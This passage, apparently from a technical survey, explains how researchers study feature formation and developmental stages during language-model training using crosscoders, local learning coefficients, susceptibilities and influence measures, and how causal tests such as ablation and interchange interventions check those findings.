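Suppose the plural feature has a strength of 2 on "dogs" and a decoder vector of (0.5, 0) at step 1,000, so it adds (1, 0) to the reconstruction. Using the same vector at step 0, when the model has no signal for plurals, would add an error and increase the penalty. Training therefore pushes the vector's norm at step 0 towards zero. By step 10,000 the vector might be (0.6, 0.8). The vector has turned by 53 degrees, but it still belongs to the same feature because the feature's strength on each input is shared across checkpoints.

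### How crosscoders can invent new features

A feature can have a norm of zero for a model and still be present in it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model.

The first is called complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 and contributes 1 to the activations at a late checkpoint but only 0.15 at an early one. For a true contribution c, training sets the crosscoder's norm d to minimise (c − d)² + λd. If λ is 0.4, d is c − 0.2, or 0 if c is below 0.2. The feature therefore gets a norm of 0.8 at the late checkpoint and 0 at the early one, so the feature seems to form later than it does.

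The other is latent decoupling, where the crosscoder uses different features for the same concept in different models. A shared feature with a strength of 1 and a norm of 1 at each of two checkpoints has a penalty of 2. Two features that each have a strength of 1 and a norm of 1 at only one checkpoint have the same combined penalty, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature.

Minder and colleagues tested for these errors by comparing a small Gemma base model with its chat version. In the L1 crosscoder, 3,176 features seemed exclusive to the chat model, but most failed a test called latent scaling. This test takes a feature's direction in the chat model and finds, separately for each model, the multiple β of that direction that best explains the model's activations. The feature is specific to the chat model if β is near zero for the base model, and equally present in both if β is about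 the same for each.

One remedy is BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch and doesn't penalise decoder norms. Representing a concept with two exclusive features then takes up two of the limited places instead of the one a shared feature would need. With BatchTopK, most of the features that looked exclusive passed the test. To test how features affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the base model's activations, passed the result through the rest of the chat model and measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's own predictions. Early in a response, the half of the features with the most chat-specific norms closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed only 6%.

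Latent scaling is harder to apply during pretraining because it tests for a feature along the same direction in both models. If the feature has turned by 90 degrees between checkpoints, β will be near zero and an old feature will look new. Minder and colleagues also say that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an existing one that has started to activate on different inputs.

Work on comparing finished models offers other partial remedies. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a crosscoder that reserves a fixed share of its features, such as 5%, for each model alone, but researchers still have to guess how many exclusive features to expect. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) checks apparently exclusive features by removing or strengthening them, and includes a null test on models with no fine-tuning difference. An equivalent test for pretraining would train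 a crosscoder on two copies of the same checkpoint, so that any feature that seemed exclusive to one copy would be a false positive.

### When features form in Pythia

The broadest crosscoder study of pretraining is *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, by Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025). They examined a middle layer in each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They chose 32 of each model's 154 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000. The largest crosscoder had 98,304 features. At each checkpoint, the crosscoders reconstructed activations about as well as SAEs trained on that checkpoint alone.

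Some features existed at step 0. They dropped suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and some gradually. Once formed, most lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that appears at step 1,000, since only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from that step or later.

Directions also changed sharply around step 1,000. A typical feature's direction before this point was nearly at right angles to its direction afterward, while later changes were more gradual. Part of this shift may only reflect how weak these features were before step 1,000, when their directions meant little. Even so, matching features across this step by direction alone would work poorly.

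To check that decoder norms measure something real, Ge and colleagues trained probes at every checkpoint to detect when each feature was active. The average correlation between a probe's error and the feature's norm was −0.867, so features with larger norms were easier to detect. This is some evidence against widespread shrinkage, which would often have let probes succeed where the norm was near zero. Shrinkage could still affect weak features, because the crosscoder's penalty, though different from L1, is almost the same for small values.

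More complex features tended to peak later. Ge and colleagues asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features on a scale from 1 (a single word or token) to 5 (a theme that spans many contexts). The correlation between complexity and peak time was 0.309, so peak time accounts for only about 10% of the variation in complexity.

The order is clearer for specific types of feature. In the larger model, features that depend on the previous token mostly formed between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help continue repeated text, mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Induction heads appear in Pythia models at around step 1,000, so many of these features seem to form long after the heads do. Perhaps the heads provide a general copying mechanism, and the model later develops separate features for the particular patterns it copies.

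Ge and colleagues propose that pretraining has two phases. In the *statistical learning phase*, the model learns how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur. Its predictions quickly came to match these frequencies, while the loss approached the lowest value that frequencies alone would allow. In the *feature learning phase*, most features form and share the available directions. The researchers measured this sharing by calculating each feature's dimensionality, which is 1 if no other feature overlaps with its direction and 1/2 if it shares that direction with one equally strong feature. The total dimensionality of all features fell at first, then rose after the turning point. In the smaller model, it reached about 70% of the number of dimensions in the activations.

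The proposal fits the earlier finding that Pythia learns simple statistics within its first few hundred steps. But it describes the order of events without showing that the statistical phase has to end before features can form. The study did not delay the learning of token frequencies to see what happened to the features.

### Linking features to performance

Ge and colleagues also tested whether the features affect what the model can do. One task used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb has to agree with "teachers" and not with "desk". For each feature, they estimated

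attribution = (strength on the original − strength on the altered input) × slope

The altered input changes whether the noun is singular or plural. The slope is how fast the model's preference for the right verb rises with the feature's strength. If a feature has a strength of 3 on one input and 0 on the other, and the slope is 0.2, its attribution is 0.6. Because the slope can change between the two inputs, the researchers averaged it over ten points.

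Features for plural nouns formed first, then features that mark the intervening phrase or its end. Three of these later features were each the largest contributor at different points in training. A similar ability therefore depended on different features over time, much as a circuit can keep its algorithm while its attention heads change.

The researchers then ranked the features by attribution. Removing the top few dozen was enough to disrupt performance at checkpoints throughout training, and keeping only the top few dozen was usually enough to restore it, except on the task of completing sentences about people such as John and Mary. These tests show that performance depends on the features at a given checkpoint, but not whether the plural features helped the later ones to form.

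Some apparent changes of feature may also be artefacts. Ge and colleagues found three features that all responded to long repeated passages but existed at separate times. Each seemed to appear suddenly and then vanish, although the model had represented much the same concept throughout. The number of these features grew with the dictionary, from three in a crosscoder with 6,144 features to eight in one with 98,304. Ge and colleagues call such splits rare and suggest that small changes in activation patterns cause them. Adding up the norms of similar features would better show when the concept first formed.

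### Which features grammar depends on

A feature can be present without affecting a particular task, so Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, tracked features by their effect on grammar. They studied Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters. Training a crosscoder on every checkpoint would have taken a lot of compute, so they picked checkpoints where accuracy on subject–verb agreement jumped or the middle-layer activations changed, and trained crosscoders on two or three of them at a time.

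In Pythia, accuracy rose from about 50% at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion. The researchers chose these two checkpoints, one at 1 billion tokens and one at 286 billion. For each feature, they estimated the *indirect effect*, which is how much setting the feature to zero would shift the model towards the wrong verb. They then calculated each checkpoint's share:

relative indirect effect at t = |effect at t| / (|effect at 1| + |effect at 2| + |effect at 3|)

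If removing a feature shifts the model by 0.2, 0.6 and 0 at three checkpoints, its shares are 0.25, 0.75 and 0. The table shows some of the features Bayazit and colleagues found. Its three checkpoints are at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens for Pythia, and 6, 55 and 341 billion for BLOOM.

| Model | What the feature responds to | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
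| Pythia | Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pythia | Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Pythia | Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| BLOOM | Main verbs in English | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| BLOOM | Relative pronouns in five languages | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The general trend was from particular words and word pieces towards grammatical categories. New features continued to become important after accuracy had levelled off. Some features mattered at 1 billion and 286 billion tokens but hardly at all at 4 billion. Many of these responded to random tokens or punctuation, so it is unclear whether they reflect a real change in the model.

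The shares don't reflect the size or sign of an effect. The researchers therefore first selected the features with the largest effects, but a feature that helps at one checkpoint and hurts at another can still look stable. And the preposition feature may have existed at 4 billion tokens without influencing verb choice. The crosscoders used the L1 penalty too, so shrinkage could affect the results. If shrinkage reduces a feature's decoder vector to zero at one checkpoint, the feature's estimated effect there will also be zero.

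In BLOOM, shared features gradually replaced features for individual languages. Bayazit and colleagues measured this by comparing the ten most important features for agreement in each language. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens, then rose well above its starting level by 341 billion, although accuracy was similar at the last two checkpoints. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of those that Hindi shared responded to punctuation or brackets. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features because their agreement is more complex. In Hindi, for example, the verb can agree with the subject or the object depending on the verb's aspect, and the most important Hindi features contained more information about both aspect and the object.

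## Measuring development by the shape of the loss

Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders describe a checkpoint through a second trained network, so some of the changes they show come from that network rather than the model. Other methods need only the loss. They measure how much it rises when the weights of the whole model or of one attention head change slightly. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory behind them, singular learning theory, for statistical models in which many different settings of the weights give the same predictions, including neural networks.

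### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

Around any trained solution there is a region of weights whose loss is at most ε higher than the solution's. As ε gets smaller, so does this region. The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how fast it shrinks. For small ε, the volume of the region is roughly

V(ε) = c·ε^λ

where c is a constant. (In some cases the formula has an extra logarithmic factor.) Three simple losses, each with its minimum at zero, show how this works:

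- *A regular model with d weights.* Changing any weight raises the loss in proportion to the square of the change, as in w₁² + … + w_d². The points with a loss below ε form a ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). The LLC is d/2.
- *The loss (u + v)².* Only the sum of the two weights matters, so raising u and lowering v by the same amount costs nothing. The low-loss region is a strip. Its width is proportional to √ε and its length doesn't depend on ε, so the LLC is 1/2. The two weights count as one.
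- *The loss u⁴.* The loss is below ε when u is between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4). The LLC is 1/4, half that of an ordinary weight, because the loss is so flat near zero.

If ε becomes 16 times smaller, the region shrinks by a factor of 16 for two regular weights, 4 for (u + v)² and 2 for u⁴. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) describes the LLC as the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small. A low LLC means the weights can change in many ways without raising the loss much, so the solution is simple in this sense.

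Older measures of flatness use second derivatives, which are zero at the minimum both for u⁴ and for a weight that has no effect, so these measures can't distinguish the two. The LLC can also distinguish networks that perform equally well on their training data. When Lau and colleagues trained image classifiers with larger learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, the LLC was lower and test accuracy was higher, although most of the training losses were almost zero.

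### Estimating the LLC from a checkpoint

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly, so Lau and colleagues explore the region at random:

1. Start from the checkpoint's weights, w*.
2. Take a small step that combines a move down the gradient on a random batch, a pull back towards w* and some random noise.
3. Repeat this many times and record the loss at each step.
4. Average the recorded losses and compare the result with the loss at w*.

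The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss nearby − loss at w*)

where n is the number of training examples and β, which Lau and colleagues set to 1/ln n, controls how strongly the gradient counts against the noise. In a flat region, the random steps keep finding weights with a low loss, so the estimate is small. If nβ is 1,000 and the loss nearby is 0.02 higher on average, the estimate is 20. Without the pull, a long run would average 1/(2nβ) on the loss u² and 1/(4nβ) on u⁴, which gives the correct LLCs of 1/2 and 1/4.

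The pull must be set so that the steps cover the whole region around the minimum without entering neighbouring ones, as *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains. Lau and colleagues found their estimates accurate in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where theory gives the true value. Few other networks can be checked this way. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives upper limits for a wider class of networks with one hidden layer, but nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer language model. Wang and colleagues say they can't guarantee their values for transformers, but have reason to trust the order, such as which of two heads has the higher LLC.

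A more serious problem for studying development is that the theory assumes w* is a minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't one. The random steps can then drift to weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint, which can make the estimate negative. A true LLC is never negative. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) shows how much this matters for five small networks trained on handwritten digits. Cai explored the weights around each checkpoint in five separate trials and subtracted three different reference losses from the same recorded averages.

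| Reference loss | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint's own loss | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| The lowest loss found near that checkpoint | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| The lowest loss found near the final checkpoint | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |

The networks appear to become more complex throughout training under the first version, and less complex under the other two. Cai therefore used the variance of the recorded losses, which needs no reference. But the random batches also add variance, which made up 77.5% of the total at epoch 40. Cai estimated this noise by testing the same weights on several batches, then subtracted it. The corrected score fell until about the middle of training and then rose, while the uncorrected score kept falling. The corrected score still isn't an LLC, because it is also affected by any slope in the loss.

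*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids the problem in another way, by measuring how far the network's predictions move instead of how far the loss rises. The checkpoint therefore doesn't have to be a minimum of the loss. The method also needs far fewer samples.

### Why the theory predicts stages

Singular learning theory describes a Bayesian learner. Such a learner doesn't settle on one set of weights. It gives every possible set a probability, which goes up or down as data arrive. The probability of a whole region depends on how well its best weights fit the data and on how much of the region fits almost as well. Watanabe's formula combines the two in a quantity called the free energy:

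free energy ≈ nL + λ ln n

Here n is the number of examples seen and L is the average loss at the region's minimum. The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.09 and an LLC of 30.

| Examples seen | Free energy, simple solution | Free energy, complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 169 | 297 |
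| 20,000 | 2,099 | 2,097 |
| 100,000 | 10,115 | 9,345 |

With little data, the simple solution is more probable. The more complex, lower-loss solution overtakes it when n/ln n, where n is the number of examples, equals the difference in LLC divided by the difference in loss. That ratio is 2,000 here, so the switch happens at about 20,000 examples. It is abrupt because a region whose free energy is lower by 10 is about 22,000 times as probable. If two solutions fit equally well, the one with the lower LLC is more probable.

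Nobody trains language models with Bayesian learning, though. Gradient descent follows a single set of weights, and it can't jump to a distant region just because that region has become more probable. No theorem shows that the two kinds of learning go through the same stages. Researchers in this area mostly accept this and use the Bayesian learner as a source of predictions to test on real networks. Some of the support comes from small autoencoders. According to *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), both kinds of learning switched rapidly between ways of encoding the data in these networks. Stages alone aren't evidence for the Bayesian account, since saddle-to-saddle dynamics predicts them too. The Bayesian account's more distinctive prediction is that the LLC should usually rise when the loss falls from one plateau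 to the next.

### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of the two-layer language model in which Wang and colleagues found the bracket heads. It has about 3 million parameters. They smoothed the curve, looked for places where it was briefly flat, and used these as boundaries between stages. This gave five stages, most of which the loss curve didn't show:

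1. The model learned which tokens tend to follow each other.
2. It learned common longer sequences, and information about position became useful.
3. Previous-token heads began to form.
4. Induction heads formed, and in-context learning improved.
5. Training settled down.

They did the same for a transformer with 50,000 parameters that had to work out a linear rule from the examples in its input. It first learned the best guess it could make without using the examples, then learned to use them, and finally specialised in the kind of problem it saw in training. Both experiments gave similar stages when repeated with new random seeds. In the linear-rule model, measures based on second derivatives didn't show clear boundaries between the stages.

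The stages come from the LLC curve alone, so finding them required no knowledge of induction heads. But the researchers interpreted each stage by looking for other measurements that changed at the same time, and they already knew from earlier work that induction heads would form in this model. With enough measurements to choose from, something will change during almost any stretch of training, yet they could explain only most of the stages. The LLC also fell while the previous-token heads were forming, so it isn't a simple count of the structure in the model. The study shows that the LLC is sensitive to real changes, but gives much weaker evidence that it could be used to identify an unfamiliar one.

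In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards instead of correct answers. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the free-energy formula to this setting by replacing the loss with regret, the gap between the reward a network gets and the best it could get. They first predicted that regret would fall in sudden steps and that the LLC would rise at each one.

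Their test was a simulated mouse looking for cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner more often than anywhere else. Networks typically went through three phases:

- The mouse moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was.
- It headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if that was on the way.
- It went straight to the cheese.

Across 25 runs, the average LLC was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, and it rose quickly at each transition. The researchers identified the phases from the mouse's behaviour, not from the LLC. However, they chose training settings in which most runs had both transitions. With some other settings, the networks went straight from the first phase to the third. During the last phase, the LLC fell slowly although the behaviour hardly changed, which the researchers interpret as the network developing simpler ways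 to do the same thing.

### One head at a time

An LLC for the whole model can show that something changed, but not where. Wang and colleagues therefore restrict it in two ways. The *weight-refined* LLC varies only the weights of one component, such as an attention head. The *data-refined* LLC uses the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code. Researchers can also combine the two.

In the same small language model, the curves for the 16 heads started out similar and then separated. Wang and colleagues grouped them by shape with a standard clustering algorithm. The groups matched the types they had assigned by studying what each head attended to and how removing it affected the model. These types were previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and "multigram" heads, which predict common sequences of three or four tokens, sometimes with gaps. In the second layer,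 heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching, had lower LLCs than heads that had memorised many sequences.

Measuring the LLC on different data also distinguished the model's two induction heads. At the end of training, their LLCs were almost the same on general text, but one head's was much higher on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in the kinds of repetition common in code. When they removed each head in turn, the patterns on which the model's predictions worsened most without this one did involve more punctuation and special characters.

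They also found a circuit that nobody had described before. They measured each head's LLC on text generated by a one-layer transformer, so the text could contain only the simpler patterns such a model can learn. From about the time the previous-token heads formed, this LLC fell in the first-layer multigram heads, relative to their LLC on ordinary text, while it rose in the second layer. Perhaps the first-layer heads were shifting from simple sequences to helping the second layer with harder ones.

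To check this, the researchers replaced the first-layer multigram heads' output with its average, but only where it fed into the second-layer bracket head. From around the predicted time, this made the model worse at closing nested brackets. By the end of training, it had little effect on brackets that weren't nested. This is better evidence for the method than the five stages, because the researchers used the LLC to form a new hypothesis and then supported it with a different kind of experiment. However, they did the detailed work on only one very small model.

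### How a component responds to the data

A susceptibility connects a component to the data more directly. It is the rate at which the component's weight-refined LLC changes, up to a constant factor, as one kind of text becomes slightly more common. Researchers don't have to retrain the model to measure it. They explore the component's weights as before, record the losses and calculate

χ = −Cov(rise in overall loss, loss on the token − overall loss)

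Cov, the covariance, is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together. Suppose three small changes to a head raise the overall loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and raise the loss on one particular token by 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The token's loss rises more than the overall loss whenever the head gets worse, so the covariance is positive and χ is about −0.013. A negative susceptibility therefore means the token depends on this head more than most tokens do.

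*Structural Inference* (2025) introduced this measure for language models and applied it to the same 3-million-parameter model, estimating it for about 164,000 tokens from each dataset. The results form a table with a row for each head and a column for each token. Singular value decomposition splits this table into modes, as it does the table of correlations in the theory of learning order. Each mode pairs a pattern in the text with a pattern across the heads. In the second mode, the text pattern contrasts repeated sequences with word endings, and the head pattern contrasts the induction circuit with the rest of the model. The calculation used no definition of induction, though recognising this pairing required knowledge of induction heads.

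Some evidence suggests that susceptibilities and sparse autoencoders find similar things. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) cites work in which half the token groups that susceptibilities found in a 14-million-parameter Pythia model matched sparse-autoencoder features from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The next section covers causal tests, along with a comparison of loss geometry with a causal circuit in Pythia-1B.

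### Choosing data to produce a structure

If researchers know how each kind of data changes each component, they can work backwards from the change they want. Suppose 1% more code raises head A's score by 2 and head B's by 1, while 1% more dialogue raises only head B's, by 1. To raise A by 2 and leave B alone, they would add 1% more code and remove 1% of the dialogue. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. In general, they write

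change in structure = χ × change in data

change in data = χ⁺ × wanted change in structure

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the table χ, which gives the smallest change in data that comes closest to the target. Some targets are out of reach because no available data would move the components that way. The equations are also exact only for very small changes.

Their first experiment targeted the induction circuit. They picked out the tokens at the induction end of the second mode and retrained the model with these tokens weighted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual in the loss, training four models at each weight. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed sooner and had higher scores. Ordinary models had one induction head, or sometimes two, and those with a weight of 4 often had three.

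This result isn't very surprising on its own, since anyone who knows what induction heads do could guess that a model won't learn to copy repeated text if that text doesn't count during training. The method adds a way to choose the tokens by measurement, although the measurements came from a model that had already formed the circuit.

In the second experiment, small transformers had to judge whether strings of round brackets were correctly nested. The training data left out strings like ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A model could therefore fit the data perfectly by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets. The omitted strings show which rule a model has learned, because only the nesting rule rejects them.

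Wang and Murfet measured how each training string affected the LLC of models that had learned each rule. Under the free-energy formula, training should favor the rule with the lower LLC when two rules fit equally well, so raising one rule's LLC should make training less likely to find it. From the measurements, they identified two kinds of string. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in (()))), and should make the nesting rule more complex. "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than the other, and closing brackets outnumber opening ones for more of their length. They should make the counting rule more complex. Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them to the training data gives no evidence about which rule is right.

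The researchers then trained 100 new models on each dataset and tested them on the left-out strings.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the left-out strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With extra "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With extra "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

After training with the "almost nested" strings, all 100 models used the counting rule. The LLCs had changed as predicted, rising for the nesting rule but hardly at all for the counting rule. The "almost equal" strings also moved the models in the intended direction. They were predicted to do this by raising the LLC of the counting rule, but the LLC fell for both rules, and further for the nesting rule. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for an equation about tiny changes.

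This experiment is good evidence that the LLC is related to what gradient descent learns, despite the gap in the theory. It also shows that a measurement on trained models can predict what new models will learn. But the experiment involved two known rules, and the researchers already had models that used each one, whereas nobody has a comparable list of rules and example models for a large language model.

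### When the same data help and when they hurt

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, ask how the effect of a training example depends on when the model sees it. They measure the influence of one example on another by

influence = −Cov(loss on example i, loss on example j)

over weights near the checkpoint. This is closely related to a susceptibility, with the loss on another example in place of a component's score. A negative value means that giving example i more weight would lower the loss on example j.

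Suppose the learner gives two solutions probabilities p and 1 − p. If the loss on example i differs by D between the solutions, and the loss on example j differs by E, switching between them adds p(1 − p)·D·E to the covariance. With D = 2 and E = 1, this is 0.5 when the solutions are equally likely and 0.18 when one has a probability of 90%. Influence should therefore peak during a transition, particularly for the examples on which the solutions differ most, and it can also change sign.

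Lee and colleagues first tested this in a deep linear network that learned the properties of eight living things. Early on, while the network was learning to separate animals from plants, training on the dog helped it learn about the sparrow. Later, while it was learning to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog made the network worse on the sparrow. This mechanism causes the temporary mistakes in the theory of learning order, such as the flying salmon.

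The researchers confirmed the pattern by retraining. In one version, they left out the dog for just 100 epochs at a time. This did the most harm to learning about the cat around epoch 3,000 and helped it the most around epoch 6,000. These two effects would partly cancel out in an overall score for the dog's influence on the cat.

Language models show similar reversals. In the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training, but this soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart. The influence of repeated sequences on one another started to grow around step 128 and peaked around step 30,000. Pythia's checkpoints were too far apart to show how this related to induction heads, so the researchers trained a similar model and saved it every 100 steps. The influence between repeated tokens rose sharply as the induction heads formed,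 but the heads' scores on the standard test for induction heads started to rise slightly earlier. In this case, influence gave no earlier warning than that test, though the test requires knowing what to look for.

In the most useful experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter transformer several times from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order. In each run, repeated sequences counted four times as much as usual during one window of 500 steps. Without the extra weight, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight in a window within the first 1,500 steps delayed them or stopped stable ones from forming. Extra weight between steps 2,000 and 2,500 had little effect on when they formed, and between steps 4,000 and 4,500 it made them form much sooner, as early as step 5,000. The extra weight sped up formation once the influence scores from the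 ordinary run were falling quickly.

The amount of repeated text in the data isn't enough to predict when induction heads form, because the timing also depends on what the model has learned by the time it sees that text. All these runs shared the same starting weights, so the useful window could be different with others. The result also makes Wang and Murfet's first experiment a little harder to interpret. They gave repeated text extra weight from the first step and the heads formed sooner, whereas here extra weight that ended early did harm. Most of the benefit in their runs may have come later in training, but neither study tested this, and the two chose their tokens differently.

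## Checking that the model uses a concept found inside it

Many studies of training begin by finding a concept in a model's activations, but the model may not use it. In Sharma and colleagues' tiny bracket transformers, for example, a probe could read nesting depth well, but erasing the depth directions didn't reduce their accuracy on distant bracket pairs. Researchers use four kinds of test, each of which establishes something different.

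| Test | What the researcher does | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Trains a probe to read the concept | The activations contain the information |
| Removal | Deletes the directions or components that carry it | The model's output depends on them |
| Swap | Replaces the concept's value with its value on another input | The output changes as the hypothesis predicts |
| Isolation | Keeps the proposed circuit and switches off the rest | The circuit is enough to produce the behaviour |

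Each test can also succeed for the wrong reason, so each needs its own controls.

### Reading a concept out

A probe is a small trained model, so a good score may reflect what the probe has learned instead of what the network has. A flexible probe for plural nouns, for example, could simply memorise which words are plural. One control is to give each word a random label, kept the same wherever the word occurs, and train a second probe on those labels. If the first probe scores 95% and the second 90%, memorisation could explain most of the result. Testing the probe on words it never saw in training also helps. Hewitt and Liang proposed controlling for memorisation in 2019, but researchers never settled how flexible a probe should be, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues point out in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025).

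Another control is to train the same probe on the untrained network. Layers with random weights still pass on a lot of information about the input, so if the probe is just as accurate there, its accuracy isn't evidence that the network learned the concept.

Sparse autoencoders should also be tested on models with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. To score a feature, they had a language model explain it from passages where it was active. A language model then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a set of examples were the ones that activated the feature. In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as those from trained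 models, particularly in the larger models.

To check the scoring method, the researchers replaced the list of numbers that usually represents each token in a trained model with new random numbers every time the token appeared. Features from this version scored close to chance, so the scores do measure something real, but much of it is present before training.

Features in the later layers of trained models did, however, respond to a wider range of tokens than those from random models, which mostly responded to one token or a few in both early and late layers. One possible explanation for the random models' high scores is that text is already sparse, since any given word or topic is absent from most sentences, and random layers largely preserve this sparsity. Heap and colleagues also note that earlier studies of one-layer transformers and chess models found clearer differences between trained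 and random networks.

### Removing it

To remove a concept, a researcher deletes the directions that carry it:

new h = h − UUᵀh

Here h is the list of activations, and the columns of U are the directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Almost any deletion can do some damage, because later layers receive activations unlike those they saw in training. For comparison, researchers therefore also delete random sets containing the same number of directions. If removing 20 concept directions lowers accuracy by 40 points but removing 20 random ones lowers it by only 2, the damage is specific to the chosen directions.

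The result of deleting a component's signal also depends on what replaces it. Setting the component's output to zero removes everything it contributes, including a constant amount that later layers may need on every input. Replacing the output with its average keeps that constant and removes only what varies between inputs. Resampling replaces the output with the component's output on a different input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports one test in which zeroing and resampling gave completely different results for the same neurons.

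Even a large effect doesn't prove that the directions represent the concept a researcher has in mind, because they could carry something else the task needs. Swapping values is a better test of whether they represent that concept.

### Swapping its value

An interchange intervention sets one internal variable to the value it would have had on a different input, and then lets the rest of the computation run as usual. Suppose someone thinks a language model adds two-digit numbers as people do on paper:

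1. Add the ones digits.
2. Set the carry to 1 if that sum is 10 or more, and otherwise to 0.
3. Add the tens digits and the carry.

For 27 + 64, the ones digits add up to 11, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. For 18 + 11, the carry is 0 and the answer is 29. To test whether certain activations represent the carry, the researcher runs the model on 18 + 11, saves those activations, and inserts them while the model works on 27 + 64. If they do represent the carry, the tens digit should now be 2 + 6 + 0 = 8, and the model should answer 81. Since 81 isn't the correct answer to either problem, the model would be unlikely to give it if the hypothesis were wrong.

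Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps where the model gives the answer that the algorithm gives after the same swap. Causal abstraction is the more general idea that an algorithm describes a network correctly if the two respond in the same way to matching interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

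τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The map ω finds the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables.

In one of their examples, the inputs x₁ to x₄ are each 0 or 1, and a network has to say whether the answer to "does x₁ equal x₂?" is the same as the answer to "does x₃ equal x₄?". Two of its neurons compute

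h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₁ and h₂ are both 0 if x₁ and x₂ match, and otherwise one of them is 1. So the concept "the first pair matches" corresponds to h₁ and h₂ being equal, which neither neuron shows alone. On the input 1, 1, 0, 0, both pairs match and the network outputs yes. If we replace h₁ and h₂ with their values from an input that starts 1, 0, the network should output no.

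Researchers seldom know in advance which directions to swap. Distributed alignment search trains a map Q, usually a rotation, that rewrites the activations h as z = Qh. It replaces a few entries of z with their values from the other input, converts the result back with Q⁻¹, and adjusts Q until the model's answers match the algorithm's. This training might create the relationship it is meant to detect.

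### When the map does the work

Sutter and colleagues prove that if Q can be any reversible function, including a nonlinear one, almost any algorithm fits any network that solves the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Some setting of each layer's activations produces every possible output.
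- The network's layers can be matched to the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption means, roughly, that the activations identify the exact input. A flexible enough map can therefore work like a lookup table. It can identify both inputs from their activations and return activations that produce the answer the algorithm predicts after the swap. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

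The researchers then showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested Pythia models on sentences like the one about John and Mary, using an algorithm with one variable: whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With flexible maps, swaps were almost perfectly accurate even in models with random weights. Swaps also worked in the models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task.

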